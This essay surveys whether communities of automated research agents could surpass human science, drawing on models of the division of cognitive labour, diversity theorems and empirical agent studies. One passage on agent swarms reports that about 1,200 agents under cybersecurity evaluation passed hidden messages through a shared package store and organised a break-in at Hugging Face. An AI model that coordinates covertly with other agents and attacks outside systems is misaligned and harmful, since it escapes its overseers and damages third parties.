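# Could a community of automated research systems outdo human science?

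## What is being compared

An automated research system is software that carries out some or all of the steps of research, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments or writing papers, with little human direction. Most such systems work on one project at a time, but *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a move towards populations of thousands that share a single pool of computing power. This move turns an old speculation into a practical question: could many automated research systems, each limited on its own, exceed the scientific capacity of human researchers by sharing results, dividing up tasks and reviewing one another's work? Scientific capacity here means how much correct, new and important knowledge a community can produce in a given time with given resources.

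### What the systems are

These systems go by several names, including "AI scientist", "co-scientist" and "hypothesis machine", all of which appear in *Quo Vadis?* (2026). There is no agreement on how much a system must do to qualify for one of them. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "AI Scientist" for a system that joins up the whole cycle, from existing knowledge and new hypotheses through experiments to revised theories, so the ability to write a research paper is not enough. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a system carry out at least one stage of research and itself select the next action within that stage. This broader definition suits the present question better, since the members of a community might well handle one stage each.

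Most recent systems are agents, which are language models connected to tools and run in a loop so that they can carry out tasks with many steps. The model's output calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and the software feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the task ends. Some people reserve the word "agent" for AI that needs no human oversight, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most systems called agents still need some.

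The base model is the trained language model inside an agent. The scaffold is the software around it, including its tools, memory, roles and critics. When a community of agents does well, the cause may be the roles and rules in its scaffold or a switch to a better base model, and a headline figure alone is rarely enough to tell which.

### Two meanings of "narrow"

A narrow system is competent at one kind of task or in one field. For most of the subject's history, programs were narrow because of how people built them. King's survey begins with DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data. BACON, a later program, rediscovered forms of known scientific laws by searching for equations that fitted tables of numbers. The robot Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to test them and used the results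 to revise the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for early drug discovery. AlphaFold 2, a recent narrow program, is extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem that people defined for it, but is of no use for finding equations as BACON did.

Many of today's narrow systems are narrow only because their builders assign them a role, telling one copy of a general model to be the statistician and another to be the critic. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent by its base model, the instructions that give it a role, and its tools. They observe that most multi-agent systems use the same base model throughout and vary only the instructions, the tools and the order of work.

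The paper then proves that a single agent can stand in for such a team. Suppose ten agents share one base model. A single agent can play the ten roles in turn. At each step, the software inserts the instructions for the next role, supplies the same history of the work so far, and queries the same model. The model therefore receives the same input in both arrangements and produces the same distribution of outputs. By induction, the whole record of the work has the same distribution too. The proof requires that the tools give the same result for the same input, that the rule for choosing the next role depend only on the visible history, and that the two arrangements share whatever randomness the model uses in producing text. The single agent also tends to use less computation, because it can store its processing of the earlier text, whereas ten separate agents each process much of that text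 afresh.

Xu and colleagues found that the single agent did about as well as the team in tests on coding, mathematics, question answering and travel planning. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind those of late 2026, and none of the benchmarks resembles a research project, so the measured result may not carry over to science. The proof does not depend on the size of the model, but it does not apply to teams that mix base models. It also leaves out elapsed time, even though one agent playing ten roles must take them one after another.

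The question with DENDRAL and Eve was whether programs with quite different skills could together amount to something like a scientist. Ten copies of a general model raise a different question, because each copy could do much more than its assigned job. The obvious comparison is then between the community and one copy doing all ten jobs.

### How people who each know little do science together

Human science is the standard example of limited members who jointly produce what none of them could produce alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 discussion of high-energy physics. One group knows part of the apparatus, another can do a certain calculation, and a third can make a certain measurement. None of them can evaluate the others' work, so they take it on trust. Together they produce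 a figure, such as the decay rate of a particle, but no single participant fully understands the evidence for it.

Scientists who divide labour in this way need to pass on their results, and they do so by publishing. The sociologist Robert Merton compared a discovery to property. At first it belongs only to the discoverer, but while it stays private it helps neither the discoverer's reputation nor science. According to *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, scientists who publish a discovery give it to everyone and expect recognition in return.

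Recognition for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. This priority rule gives scientists a strong reason to share what they know, though winner-take-all credit can also encourage secrecy and sloppy work, according to an article in Scientific American. Some philosophers think the rule also spreads researchers sensibly across competing lines of work. This matters because, as Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), a community can gain when some members pursue an approach that everyone considers weaker. Rubin and Schneider object in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that the formal models behind this defence of the rule leave out important aspects of how people receive credit.

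Human science relies on peer review and replication to check its work. Peer reviewers screen proposals and papers for sound method, originality and significance. Replication tests whether a result holds up when another laboratory repeats the experiment, often under slightly different conditions. Both work less well than their reputation suggests. John Ioannidis and collaborators found that scientists seldom attempt replications and that contradicted results persist in the literature. Reviewers of the same paper often disagree, and studies have documented bias by nationality, prestige and gender. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism stood for 12 years before it was debunked. A fair comparison measures automated systems against human science as it is actually practised, including these failures.

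### Ways of organising agents

The idea of copying the arrangement in software is more than forty years old. In *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981) argued that the success of science depends on concurrency (many people work at the same time) and pluralism (rival views can coexist). To imitate this, they developed a variant of a programming language called Ether, in which separate processes could propose, support or oppose a claim in parallel. Their models of scientific behaviour were deliberately simple, and general language models that could fill these roles came decades later.

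Asaria and colleagues, who see themselves as continuing that work, sort current systems by how they organise their agents. In a pipeline, the designer fixes a sequence of stages in advance, such as idea, experiment, analysis and paper. A pipeline works well for a single project but cannot go beyond it.

A planner is a supervising agent that assigns every other agent its next task. Google's Co-Scientist, which generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses, is one example. One objection to planners is that a planner needs advance knowledge of which questions will be worth the effort, and in research nobody has that knowledge in one place.

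A swarm is a set of agents in a shared environment without institutions. Its members tend to repeat one another. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which a language model produced 4,000 research ideas, of which about 95% were duplicates. Swarms can also organise themselves in ways that nobody intended. Asaria and colleagues describe a case from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. The agents used these messages to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days they had coordinators and separate workstreams.

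The remaining form is a community with institutions, meaning rules for who gets resources, who reviews whom, what goes on the record and how reputation accumulates. From here on, "agent community" means a population of agents that share results, criticise one another and build on earlier work under some set of rules. Asaria and colleagues have built one, Research City, in which agents submit proposals and compete for computing budget. One form can also contain another. Once a proposal wins funding there, about a hundred agents carry it out as a pipeline.

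Asaria and colleagues advocate for institutions, so their verdicts on the other three forms deserve some caution. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested their society against a swarm or a planner with the same amount of computing.

### Three rivals

The literature compares a community of automated research systems with one of its own members, a single system with the same total computing budget, or human specialists, often without specifying which. Suppose one agent solves 10 out of 100 problems, a community of fifty such agents solves 30, one agent with fifty times the usual computing budget solves 40, and human specialists in the field solve 60. The community then outdoes its individual members, but not the single agent with the same total budget or the human specialists.

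The easiest comparison for a community to win is against its own individual members, because fifty agents usually use fifty times the resources of one. A stricter comparison holds total resources fixed and varies only whether the agents interact. Asaria and colleagues cite one small experiment of this kind, by Liu and colleagues in 2025, in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced findings that were better and more novel than those of independent agents with the same resources. This is evidence that organised agents do better than isolated ones, but it does not show how a single system would have done with the resources of all 16.

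A fair comparison between a community and one strong system gives both the same amount of computing. Even then, the single system may take far longer to finish, and "strong" may mean either the same base model run for longer or a better base model. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives a general argument for the single system. A collective needs tasks that split into parallel parts and has to spend effort on communication, so a comparably fast single mind should do at least as well at anything. Groups do bring varied knowledge and approaches, but the guide replies that one fast system could also try varied approaches at different times. Much of the dispute depends on the empirical question of whether real models vary their approach when run again.

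The third comparison is with the human research community. The usual point of reference is Bostrom's book, which named the idea of a superhuman collective. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* page, following the book, defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Current systems include existing collectives, so this standard is far higher than the one at issue here. A community of agents could do modestly better than human researchers, and only in science, and still fall well short of Bostrom's definition. It could also outperform human science but do worse than a single strong system.

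The answer depends as well on what one counts. Volume is the easiest thing to measure and the least informative, since software can turn out papers at almost any rate. Correctness takes more work, and the public record often does not allow it. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that someone would need to reproduce a run. The share that reported any method for checking novelty was also 38%, so a claim that a system found something new frequently rests on nobody having looked very hard. (Ding and colleagues treat the novelty figure as a rough indication, because their coders agreed less about it than about released files.)

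Importance is even harder to judge, since researchers may take years to decide what mattered. Counting solved problems avoids much of this difficulty because people posed the problems beforehand and wanted the answers. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can also confirm that an answer is right. But such a count favours fields with checkable answers and leaves out the work of finding good questions, which King lists among the things people still do better than machines.

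### Four views

The optimistic view is that a community of limited systems could surpass human science in much the way that human science surpasses any one scientist, by dividing the work, sharing results and correcting errors. The opposing view is that exchanging messages will not give a community an ability that every member lacks. A third view is that the outcome depends mostly on the strength of the base model, so one strong system would match or beat a community on the same budget. A fourth is that people remain necessary however capable the systems become, above all for choosing what to investigate. In a set of perspectives published by Binz et al. (2025), Botvinick and Gershman argue that humans should keep responsibility for deciding the scientific roadmap.

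## The case that a community of limited systems could surpass human science

Optimists cite human science as a precedent. The physicists Hardwig describes could measure a particle's decay only as a group, so a group can do something that none of its members can do alone. Optimists see no reason why the members must be human.

### What groups of people do better than individuals

*Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists several ways groups outperform individuals. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there because its staff have different skills. Members of a group can teach one another things that would take each of them much longer to work out alone. They can also catch one another's mistakes, and when they average their estimates,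 their random errors tend to cancel out.

Experiments on small groups mostly support this. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had proposed it. In 1938, Thorndike found that groups did better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In 1952, Taylor and Faust found that groups beat individuals at problems like the game of twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs.

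These experiments compare several people with one, so they show that groups can outperform their own members, but not what one person could do with four times as long. A group can also produce a lot and still judge poorly. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts page points out that a company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that many outsiders had already seen a mistake that the company was slow to correct.

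### Why a community should spread its bets

A larger group gains little if everyone in it tries the same thing. Kitcher imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist chooses it. If it doesn't work, they all fail.

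Kitcher's case for dividing the community between two methods rests on diminishing returns. He supposes that n scientists working on a method will find the answer with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and k sets how quickly the probability approaches p as staff are added. He also assumes that at most one of the methods will succeed, so their probabilities can be added.

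In a community of 20 scientists, with a ceiling of 60% for crystallography, a ceiling of 30% for model-building, and k = 0.2, the chance of success is 59% if everyone chooses crystallography. It rises to 79% if 12 choose crystallography and 8 build models, which is the best possible split. Moving those eight people loses only about 4 percentage points from crystallography and adds 24 from model-building. In general, the best number for the stronger method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where N is the size of the community and p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings of the stronger and weaker methods.

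Ambition can bring the scientists close to this split without anyone directing them. Suppose they all want a prize, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. When all 20 work on crystallography, each has about a 3% chance of the prize, while the first person to switch to model-building would have about 5%. People keep switching until 15 are on crystallography and 5 on models. The community's chance of success is then 76%, nearly as high as with the best split.

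Ambition works less well when a method needs a critical mass of people before it makes any progress. One person who switches to it achieves almost nothing, so a large community can stay stuck on a single method. Kitcher's remedy is for whole laboratories to switch together. Kitcher's model may also be fragile. According to Weisberg's project page on the *Division of Cognitive Labor*, it behaves quite differently when two of its key assumptions are slightly weaker.

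Even if we accept the arithmetic, it is a reason for trying different approaches, which does not require many separate researchers. Kitcher describes the best split of the workforce as the one that a "philosopher-monarch" with full control of it would choose, and a single AI system could divide its computing time in the same proportions.

### Searching without a map

Researchers usually have to try an approach to find out what it is worth, unlike Kitcher's chemists, who know their options and the odds. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates this kind of search on a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square represents one approach to a topic, which combines a question with particular instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Similar approaches are close together. A square's height represents how important the approach's findings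 would be, and the grid has two hills surrounded by flat, worthless ground.

The simulated scientists start on the flat ground and can see only the squares next to them. "Followers" head for the best neighbouring square that someone has already explored. "Mavericks" prefer unexplored squares. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to climb. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in 80 rounds on average, whereas ten followers never found both. When Weisberg and Muldoon added 10 mavericks to 400 followers, the share of the hills that the community explored rose from 17% to 28%. They concluded that mavericks help followers out of dead ends, and that a mixture of the two is probably best because maverick research costs more.

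In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) reported mistakes in the code. A "greater than or equal to" sign that should have been "greater than" made isolated followers on flat ground step back and forth between the same two squares forever. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time.

With the code repaired, mavericks no longer helped followers. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills on their own and 21% alongside 50 mavericks. In 200 rounds, 100 controls explored 67% of the hills, against 37% for 100 mavericks. On this landscape, ignoring colleagues worked better than either following them or avoiding the squares they had explored. A hundred "swarm" scientists, who respond to colleagues by turning away from anyone working too close to them, did better still, exploring 86% of the hills in 200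 rounds. That comparison is uneven, since swarm scientists keep moving after they reach a peak and the other types stop there, but the swarm also found both peaks slightly sooner than the controls. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language, but found that small changes to the agents' rules can make an important difference.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, revived the case for a mixed community by changing the rules of the original model. In that model, followers spend much of their time repeating finished work, and no scientist knows what lies beyond the next square. Thoma replaced followers with "extractors", who work close to somebody else's best result without repeating it, and mavericks with "explorers", who go as far as they can from other people's work. She then varied how far the scientists could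 see and move.

Groups made up entirely of explorers did best for most of the search when their members could see and move only one square. When members could see and move three squares or more, mixed groups did best. At ten squares, the mixed groups' results also varied less. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation was 3.1 percentage points for groups with 40% explorers, compared with 12.5 for groups of extractors alone. When everyone could see and reach the whole grid, mixed groups still did best, but progress was slower than at ten squares. Thoma attributes this to extractors neglecting the lower hill once someone had found the higher one.

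How much sharing helps also depends on the structure of the problem. In a second model by Alexander and colleagues, each scientist accepts or rejects each of 96 propositions, and the value of each choice depends on some of the scientist's other choices. Scientists change one belief at a time and keep any change that helps. In the version with sharing, everyone else then copies that change. Where each choice depended on eight others and the values followed a regular pattern, sharing cut the average search from about 995 steps to about 253. Where the values were random, sharing barely affected the quality of the final beliefs (0.70 with sharing and 0.68 without, on a scale from 0 to 1). A change that helps one scientist can harm another who holds different beliefs.

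Nobody knows which of these landscapes a real field of science resembles. The simulations therefore support the conditional claim that a mixed community can search better than a uniform one if its members can find and use work somewhat unlike their own.

### When a mixed team beats the best individuals

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, used a theorem to argue that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individual performers. By diversity they meant differences in how people represent and approach a problem, which need not follow differences of race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains. *The Logic of Diversity* gives the example of weak problem solvers who take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. If they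 get stuck in different places, the team can keep going.

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, sets out what the theorem assumes:

- There is a finite set of possible solutions, and exactly one of them is the best.
- A solver never moves to a worse solution. Once it has stopped, running it again changes nothing.
- Every solver sometimes stops short of the best solution.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on.
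- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

Thompson, a mathematician, objects that the conclusion is little more than a restatement of these assumptions. Her example has six types of solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce at least one solver of every type, and a team with every type always reaches the best solution. The 50 best performers from 10,000 throws, however, will almost certainly be 50 copies of the same top solver. Running the same solver again gains nothing, so the 50 copies do no better than one, and they sometimes get stuck. The random team wins because it contains the top solver and all the others. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as originally stated and needs the further assumption that no two solutions have the same value.

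Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which does not depend on the theorem. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a ring and gave each a random value. Each solver had three jump lengths between 1 and 20, and tried them in turn until none led to a better solution. A team of ten solvers picked at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better than a team of the ten best individual solvers. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness. Teams she made as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random team.

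The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity reading in 2019. Singer and Garzino Demo still rely on it in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), arguing that diverse groups do better because they generate and consider a wider range of solutions. But the result depends on the random landscape. On smoother landscapes, where skill in one region carries over to the next, teams of top performers do better, although a larger pool of methods can restore the advantage of diverse teams. Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) and cautiously concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

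Two of the theorem's assumptions matter a great deal for AI. The first is that some member of the pool can always make further progress when the others are stuck. Critics say that pooling members cannot supply an ability they all lack. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the members' abilities jointly cover the problem. The second assumption is that a solver gains nothing from running twice, so extra copies add nothing. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm sent to paint a house would all paint the same wall. Copies of a language model vary somewhat, since they generate text with some randomness, but the theorem gives no reason to expect much from a community of nearly identical members.

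### The argument applied to AI

Singer and Garzino Demo believe AI could surpass people in every intellectual field, but they think companies are taking the wrong approach by building, testing and selling single models. In their view, breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents, which have three advantages over a single system.

They call the first "hypothesis breadth". A diverse group considers more possibilities, and one member can often continue where another had to stop. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and Watson and Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used those constraints to work out the double helix.

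A diverse group is also less likely to settle on an answer too early. For decades, doctors disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them almost stopped. A few people continued it, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence for the bacterial explanation. A more uniform community might have abandoned the correct idea.

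The remaining advantage comes from combining caution with boldness. A researcher who stays close to the evidence will miss some big discoveries, and one who goes far beyond it will often be wrong. Few people do both well, but a community can have members of each kind. Singer and Garzino Demo add that diversity in human groups causes misunderstandings and personal conflict. They expect AI agents to avoid the personal conflict, and the remaining drawbacks to be mostly the computing required.

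They offer no experiment, and their historical cases are all successes. A fair test would also count the unpopular ideas that communities kept alive for decades and that turned out to be wrong. They argue against the single superintelligent model, so their argument is mainly about how a community compares with one strong system. But it does not compare the two on the same computing budget.

Singer and Garzino Demo also admit that current systems lack the diversity their argument needs. Many large models contain separate components called "experts" and send each piece of text to only some of them. They do not count these experts as a diverse group, because developers train them all together towards one objective, which gives them the same blind spots. Telling a model to criticise its own work is not enough either, because the critic shares any gaps in the model's training.

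They propose three sources of diversity. Developers can increase the randomness in how a model produces text, give copies different perspectives, or combine models with different training data and designs. They expect combining different models to produce the deepest diversity, because such models are less likely to make the same mistakes. They are less consistent when they say that one copy told to reason as an economist and another told to reason as a political theorist can bring the benefits of diversity, because these copies would share the same gaps as the self-critic. The whole argument depends on how much real models differ, which is an empirical question.

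Two earlier accounts reach a similar conclusion through different arguments. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task. Research and development also consists of such tasks, so services could automate it piece by piece, including the development of new services, without any single system needing to do everything. Of the optimistic accounts, this one most clearly describes a community of narrow systems.

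Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* (2020) starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle roughly the same range of intellectual tasks as people. Ngo argues that anyone who trained one would have a strong incentive to run many copies, and that copies that shared what they learned could achieve more together than any of them alone. Because each copy is already general, his argument supports the power of communities but does not show that narrow systems would be enough.

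### What machines add to the human precedent

Human science already divides its work, supports rival approaches and reviews results, so a machine community would not surpass it just by doing the same. Its members would have to be about as capable as scientists, or it would need other advantages large enough to make up the difference. Machines do have some advantages that people lack. They are easy to copy, can work fast and can share complete records, and designers can set their incentives directly.

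Copying is the most obvious of these. A new scientist needs many years of education, while a trained model can run in as many copies as the hardware allows. In Kitcher's model, though, extra workers help only to a limited extent. In the example with two methods, doubling the community from 20 to 40 raises the best chance of success from 79% to 88%. Without a new method, adding workers can't raise it above 90%, the sum of the two methods' ceilings. Copies are more useful when there are many separate problems, since each copy can work on a different one.

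None of these models accounts for speed, because they count rounds of research, not years. Thoma suggests treating a round in Weisberg and Muldoon's model as about two months, which makes 200 rounds about 33 years. Agents that finished a round in a day would complete the same search in under seven months. They would search no better than people but would produce more knowledge in a given time, which is part of scientific capacity. The gain applies only to research that can proceed at the speed of a computer.

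The theory is more informative about sharing records. An agent can leave a full account of its work, including the failures that people rarely publish, and every other agent can use it immediately. That should help in the conditions where Thoma's mixed groups did well. But progress in her simulations also slowed when everyone could see everything. Singer and Garzino Demo themselves cite research in which closely connected groups with similar methods seized on early results and settled on worse approaches. A designer might therefore get better results by letting some groups work separately for a while.

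Machines may have their clearest advantage in incentives. In Thoma's simulations with a range of ten squares, extractors were more than four times as productive as explorers, even though the community needed both. Human science has to attract people to the less productive role with grants, prestige or the thrill of novelty, whereas the designer of an agent community can assign agents to it. Braga-Neto (2026), in *The AI Scientific Community*, proposes a swarm of virtual laboratories with an adjustable "exploration rate", which would start high and fall as the search went on. Laboratories would vote for one another's work, much as scientists cite papers, and the successful ones would grow. Braga-Neto is still building the system and has reported no results. The theory supports having an adjustable rate but offers little help in setting it, because Kitcher's formula gives the best split only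 to someone who already knows how likely each method is to succeed.

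## The objection that limited parts do not make a capable whole

Copying, speed and complete records multiply what the members of a community can already do. Critics answer that if no member can produce a certain idea, no arrangement of the members will produce it. Some add that a hard problem needs a single mind that holds all of it, that no number of weak minds can match a strong one, or that mistakes accumulate as work passes between agents. These four arguments depend on different facts, though people often conflate them.

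### The fallacy of composition

The argument that a whole must be limited because its parts are limited is an instance of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of an investigative team that may be poor even though every member is an excellent researcher, because the members cannot work together. The reverse mistake, the fallacy of division, is to infer that everyone on an excellent team is an excellent researcher, when some essential members may do administrative work.

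Some properties pass from the parts to the whole. Fallacy Files, a reference website on faulty arguments, calls them "expansive", a term it takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Visibility is expansive because a thing whose parts are all visible is itself visible, but invisibility is not, since every visible object consists of atoms too small to see. Inability passes to the whole only in some cases. Ten people who cannot lift a piano alone may lift it together, but ten people who know no Finnish cannot translate a Finnish letter, however they divide the sentences.

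Optimists can make a similar mistake. Human science outdoes any one scientist, but it does not follow that other groups of limited members will outdo their individual members. A crowd on a railway platform also has limited members, and it produces no science. Both optimists and objectors need to explain what each member contributes and how the contributions combine.

### An ability that every member lacks

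Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a chance c of producing the right idea, and that the attempts are independent. Then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − c)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − c)^k. If c is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but about 700 attempts give an even chance, and 10,000 attempts succeed more than 99.99% of the time. The objection can therefore be badly wrong when c is small. It is correct when c is zero, because then no number of attempts helps.

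Language models pick each piece of text at random from a distribution that gives almost every continuation some chance, so c is rarely exactly zero. It can still be too small to matter. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) describes an attempt to train small models on physics problems in which a familiar formula stops applying. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to make similar ones more likely. For seven of eight difficult kinds of problem, about 8,500 attempts at each produced no correct answers to reinforce.

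Even that result does not prove that c was zero. If the attempts were independent, the result is compatible with a c as high as 0.00035, and at that rate 10,000 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. It is also compatible with a c a thousand times smaller, which would require about two million attempts for an even chance of success. A community working on an unsolved problem cannot tell which case it is in.

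Training can raise c, but researchers disagree about how far. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning and finds that it mostly makes them finish more often and more reliably. In a random sample, human checkers confirmed ten reasoning steps that looked new, but nine of them already appeared among the original model's own attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is more hopeful, reporting that training focused on problems near the edge of a model's ability made it able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. But a model with a c of 0.001 would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the training may have turned rare successes into common ones.

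### What critics and training texts leave out

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, apply the missing-ability argument to real systems. Many of these assign one agent the role of critic. Bisht and colleagues argue that critics only select among candidates that the base model has already produced. A critic can move a good idea from tenth place to first, but it cannot add an idea that the model never proposes. They also think that developers make the problem worse when they tune models towards answers that people prefer, because this thins out unusual answers. (They report that 12 models gave rather similar hypotheses.)

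Critics' other main objection is that models learn from the written record, which omits much of what laboratory researchers know. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which researchers use without writing it down. In battery research, for example, they know which published recipes tend to produce impurities and which measurements depend more on the shape of the sample than on the material. Failures go unrecorded too, because journals prefer positive results. Several groups may test a family of materials and drop it without publishing what they found. An agent cannot recover this information by searching the literature, and a thousand agents trained on the same papers would all lack it.

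Bisht and colleagues add that a model trained on accepted science will be biased against results that contradict it. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the theory of crystals ruled out. Bisht and colleagues suggest that a statistical model would probably have discarded it. But human colleagues were also hostile to the finding for years, and Shechtman won the argument because the pattern was real and other people could eventually explain it. Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased, but they think the fair comparison is with human science as a whole, which uses review and replication to correct its members.

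They restrict the argument to the natural sciences and do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where a proof-checking program can verify a result or locate the error within seconds. They think more scale and better scaffolds will not be enough to produce autonomous AI scientists in the natural sciences, but they do not think such scientists are impossible.

The point about critics holds for a critic that ranks finished candidates. It is weaker for one that sends comments back for another draft, and Bisht and colleagues themselves list this kind among the usual components. The model then starts from a different text, and a sharp criticism may make the right idea far more likely than the original question did. The formula for repeated attempts treats c as fixed, but c depends on the text the model is given.

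### How much the base model explains

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found that the base model accounted for 41.4% of explained variance in success and the scaffold for 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues cite this result to show that scaffolds matter little. The two papers are not independent, since Jablonka and Krishnan worked on both.

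Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required it to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify unknown ions in a simulated solution. The base models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all much less capable than the models of late 2026.

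The researchers first gave each model diagnostic questions to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. Strictly, the 41.4% is the share attributed to reasoning ability. The task and its scope accounted for another 30.1%. All these figures are shares of the variance that the statistical model could explain, not of all the variance in success.

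The 1.5% figure comes from comparing only two similar scaffolds. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. In the other, it made the calls in a structured format. Both ran one agent in a loop, with no critic or collaborating agents. A factor that hardly varies cannot explain much variation, so the choice among three models of very different strength was almost bound to matter more than the choice between two similar loops. The study is good evidence that the choice between these loops matters little, but it did not test communities. Ríos-García and colleagues observe that their agents lacked the peer review, replication and reputations that discipline human scientists.

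### Where a new ability could come from

A community can do what no member could do alone if its members lack different things. Suppose a discovery takes one insight from chemistry and one from statistics. Agent A finds the chemical insight in one attempt out of ten but never the statistical one, while agent B finds the statistical insight equally often but never the chemical one. Each agent alone has a c of zero, yet one joint attempt in a hundred succeeds. Singer and Garzino Demo see this pattern in the discovery of DNA's structure. Working together would not help if all the members lacked the same insight.

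Experiments can supply what every member lacks. The ten people with the Finnish letter could translate it if they found a dictionary, and Shechtman did not have to imagine five-fold symmetry before seeing it. The claim that critics only reorder a model's proposals applies to a system that takes in nothing from outside. Bisht and colleagues also give an example of filling the gap left by unpublished failures. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses, and the conditions it chose for making new vanadium selenite compounds did better than those chosen by experienced chemists. A community of agents that ran its own experiments and kept the failures would build up such a record as it worked, though a single attempt to make a material can take months.

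New information is useful only if agents act on it, and those in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues often did not. In 68% of the records the researchers analysed, the agent obtained a result and did not use it. Agents revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%. However, ignoring results is less closely tied to failure than these figures suggest, because agents did so most often (82%) in the procedural tasks, which they did best.

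Storing results improves the odds of success even more than experiments do, because agents can reach in stages an idea that they would almost never reach in one attempt. If a proof takes ten steps and an agent has a 10% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten in a single attempt is one in ten billion. But if somebody can recognise each correct step and save it for the next agent, each step takes ten attempts on average, and the whole proof takes about a hundred.

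This depends on others being able to recognise and use partial progress, which Ríos-García and colleagues tested in part. They gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including its reasoning and observations. In procedural tasks, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. When the task was to work out a molecule's structure, identify ions or plan a chemical synthesis, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. Opening steps are less useful than a finished result that others can rely on, but the experiment shows that agents can inherit work and still have the hard part left to do.

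### Recognising the right answer

Repeated attempts and stored steps both need a checker. With a c of 0.001, 10,000 attempts produce about 10 right answers and 9,990 wrong ones. Even a checker that passes every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones accepts about 100 wrong answers along with the 10 right ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are right, and running more attempts doesn't change that percentage.

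A second check with the same error rate would raise the figure from 9% to 91% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If both checks pass the same wrong answers, the figure stays at 9%. Errors that systems tend to share are called correlated errors, and they make agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

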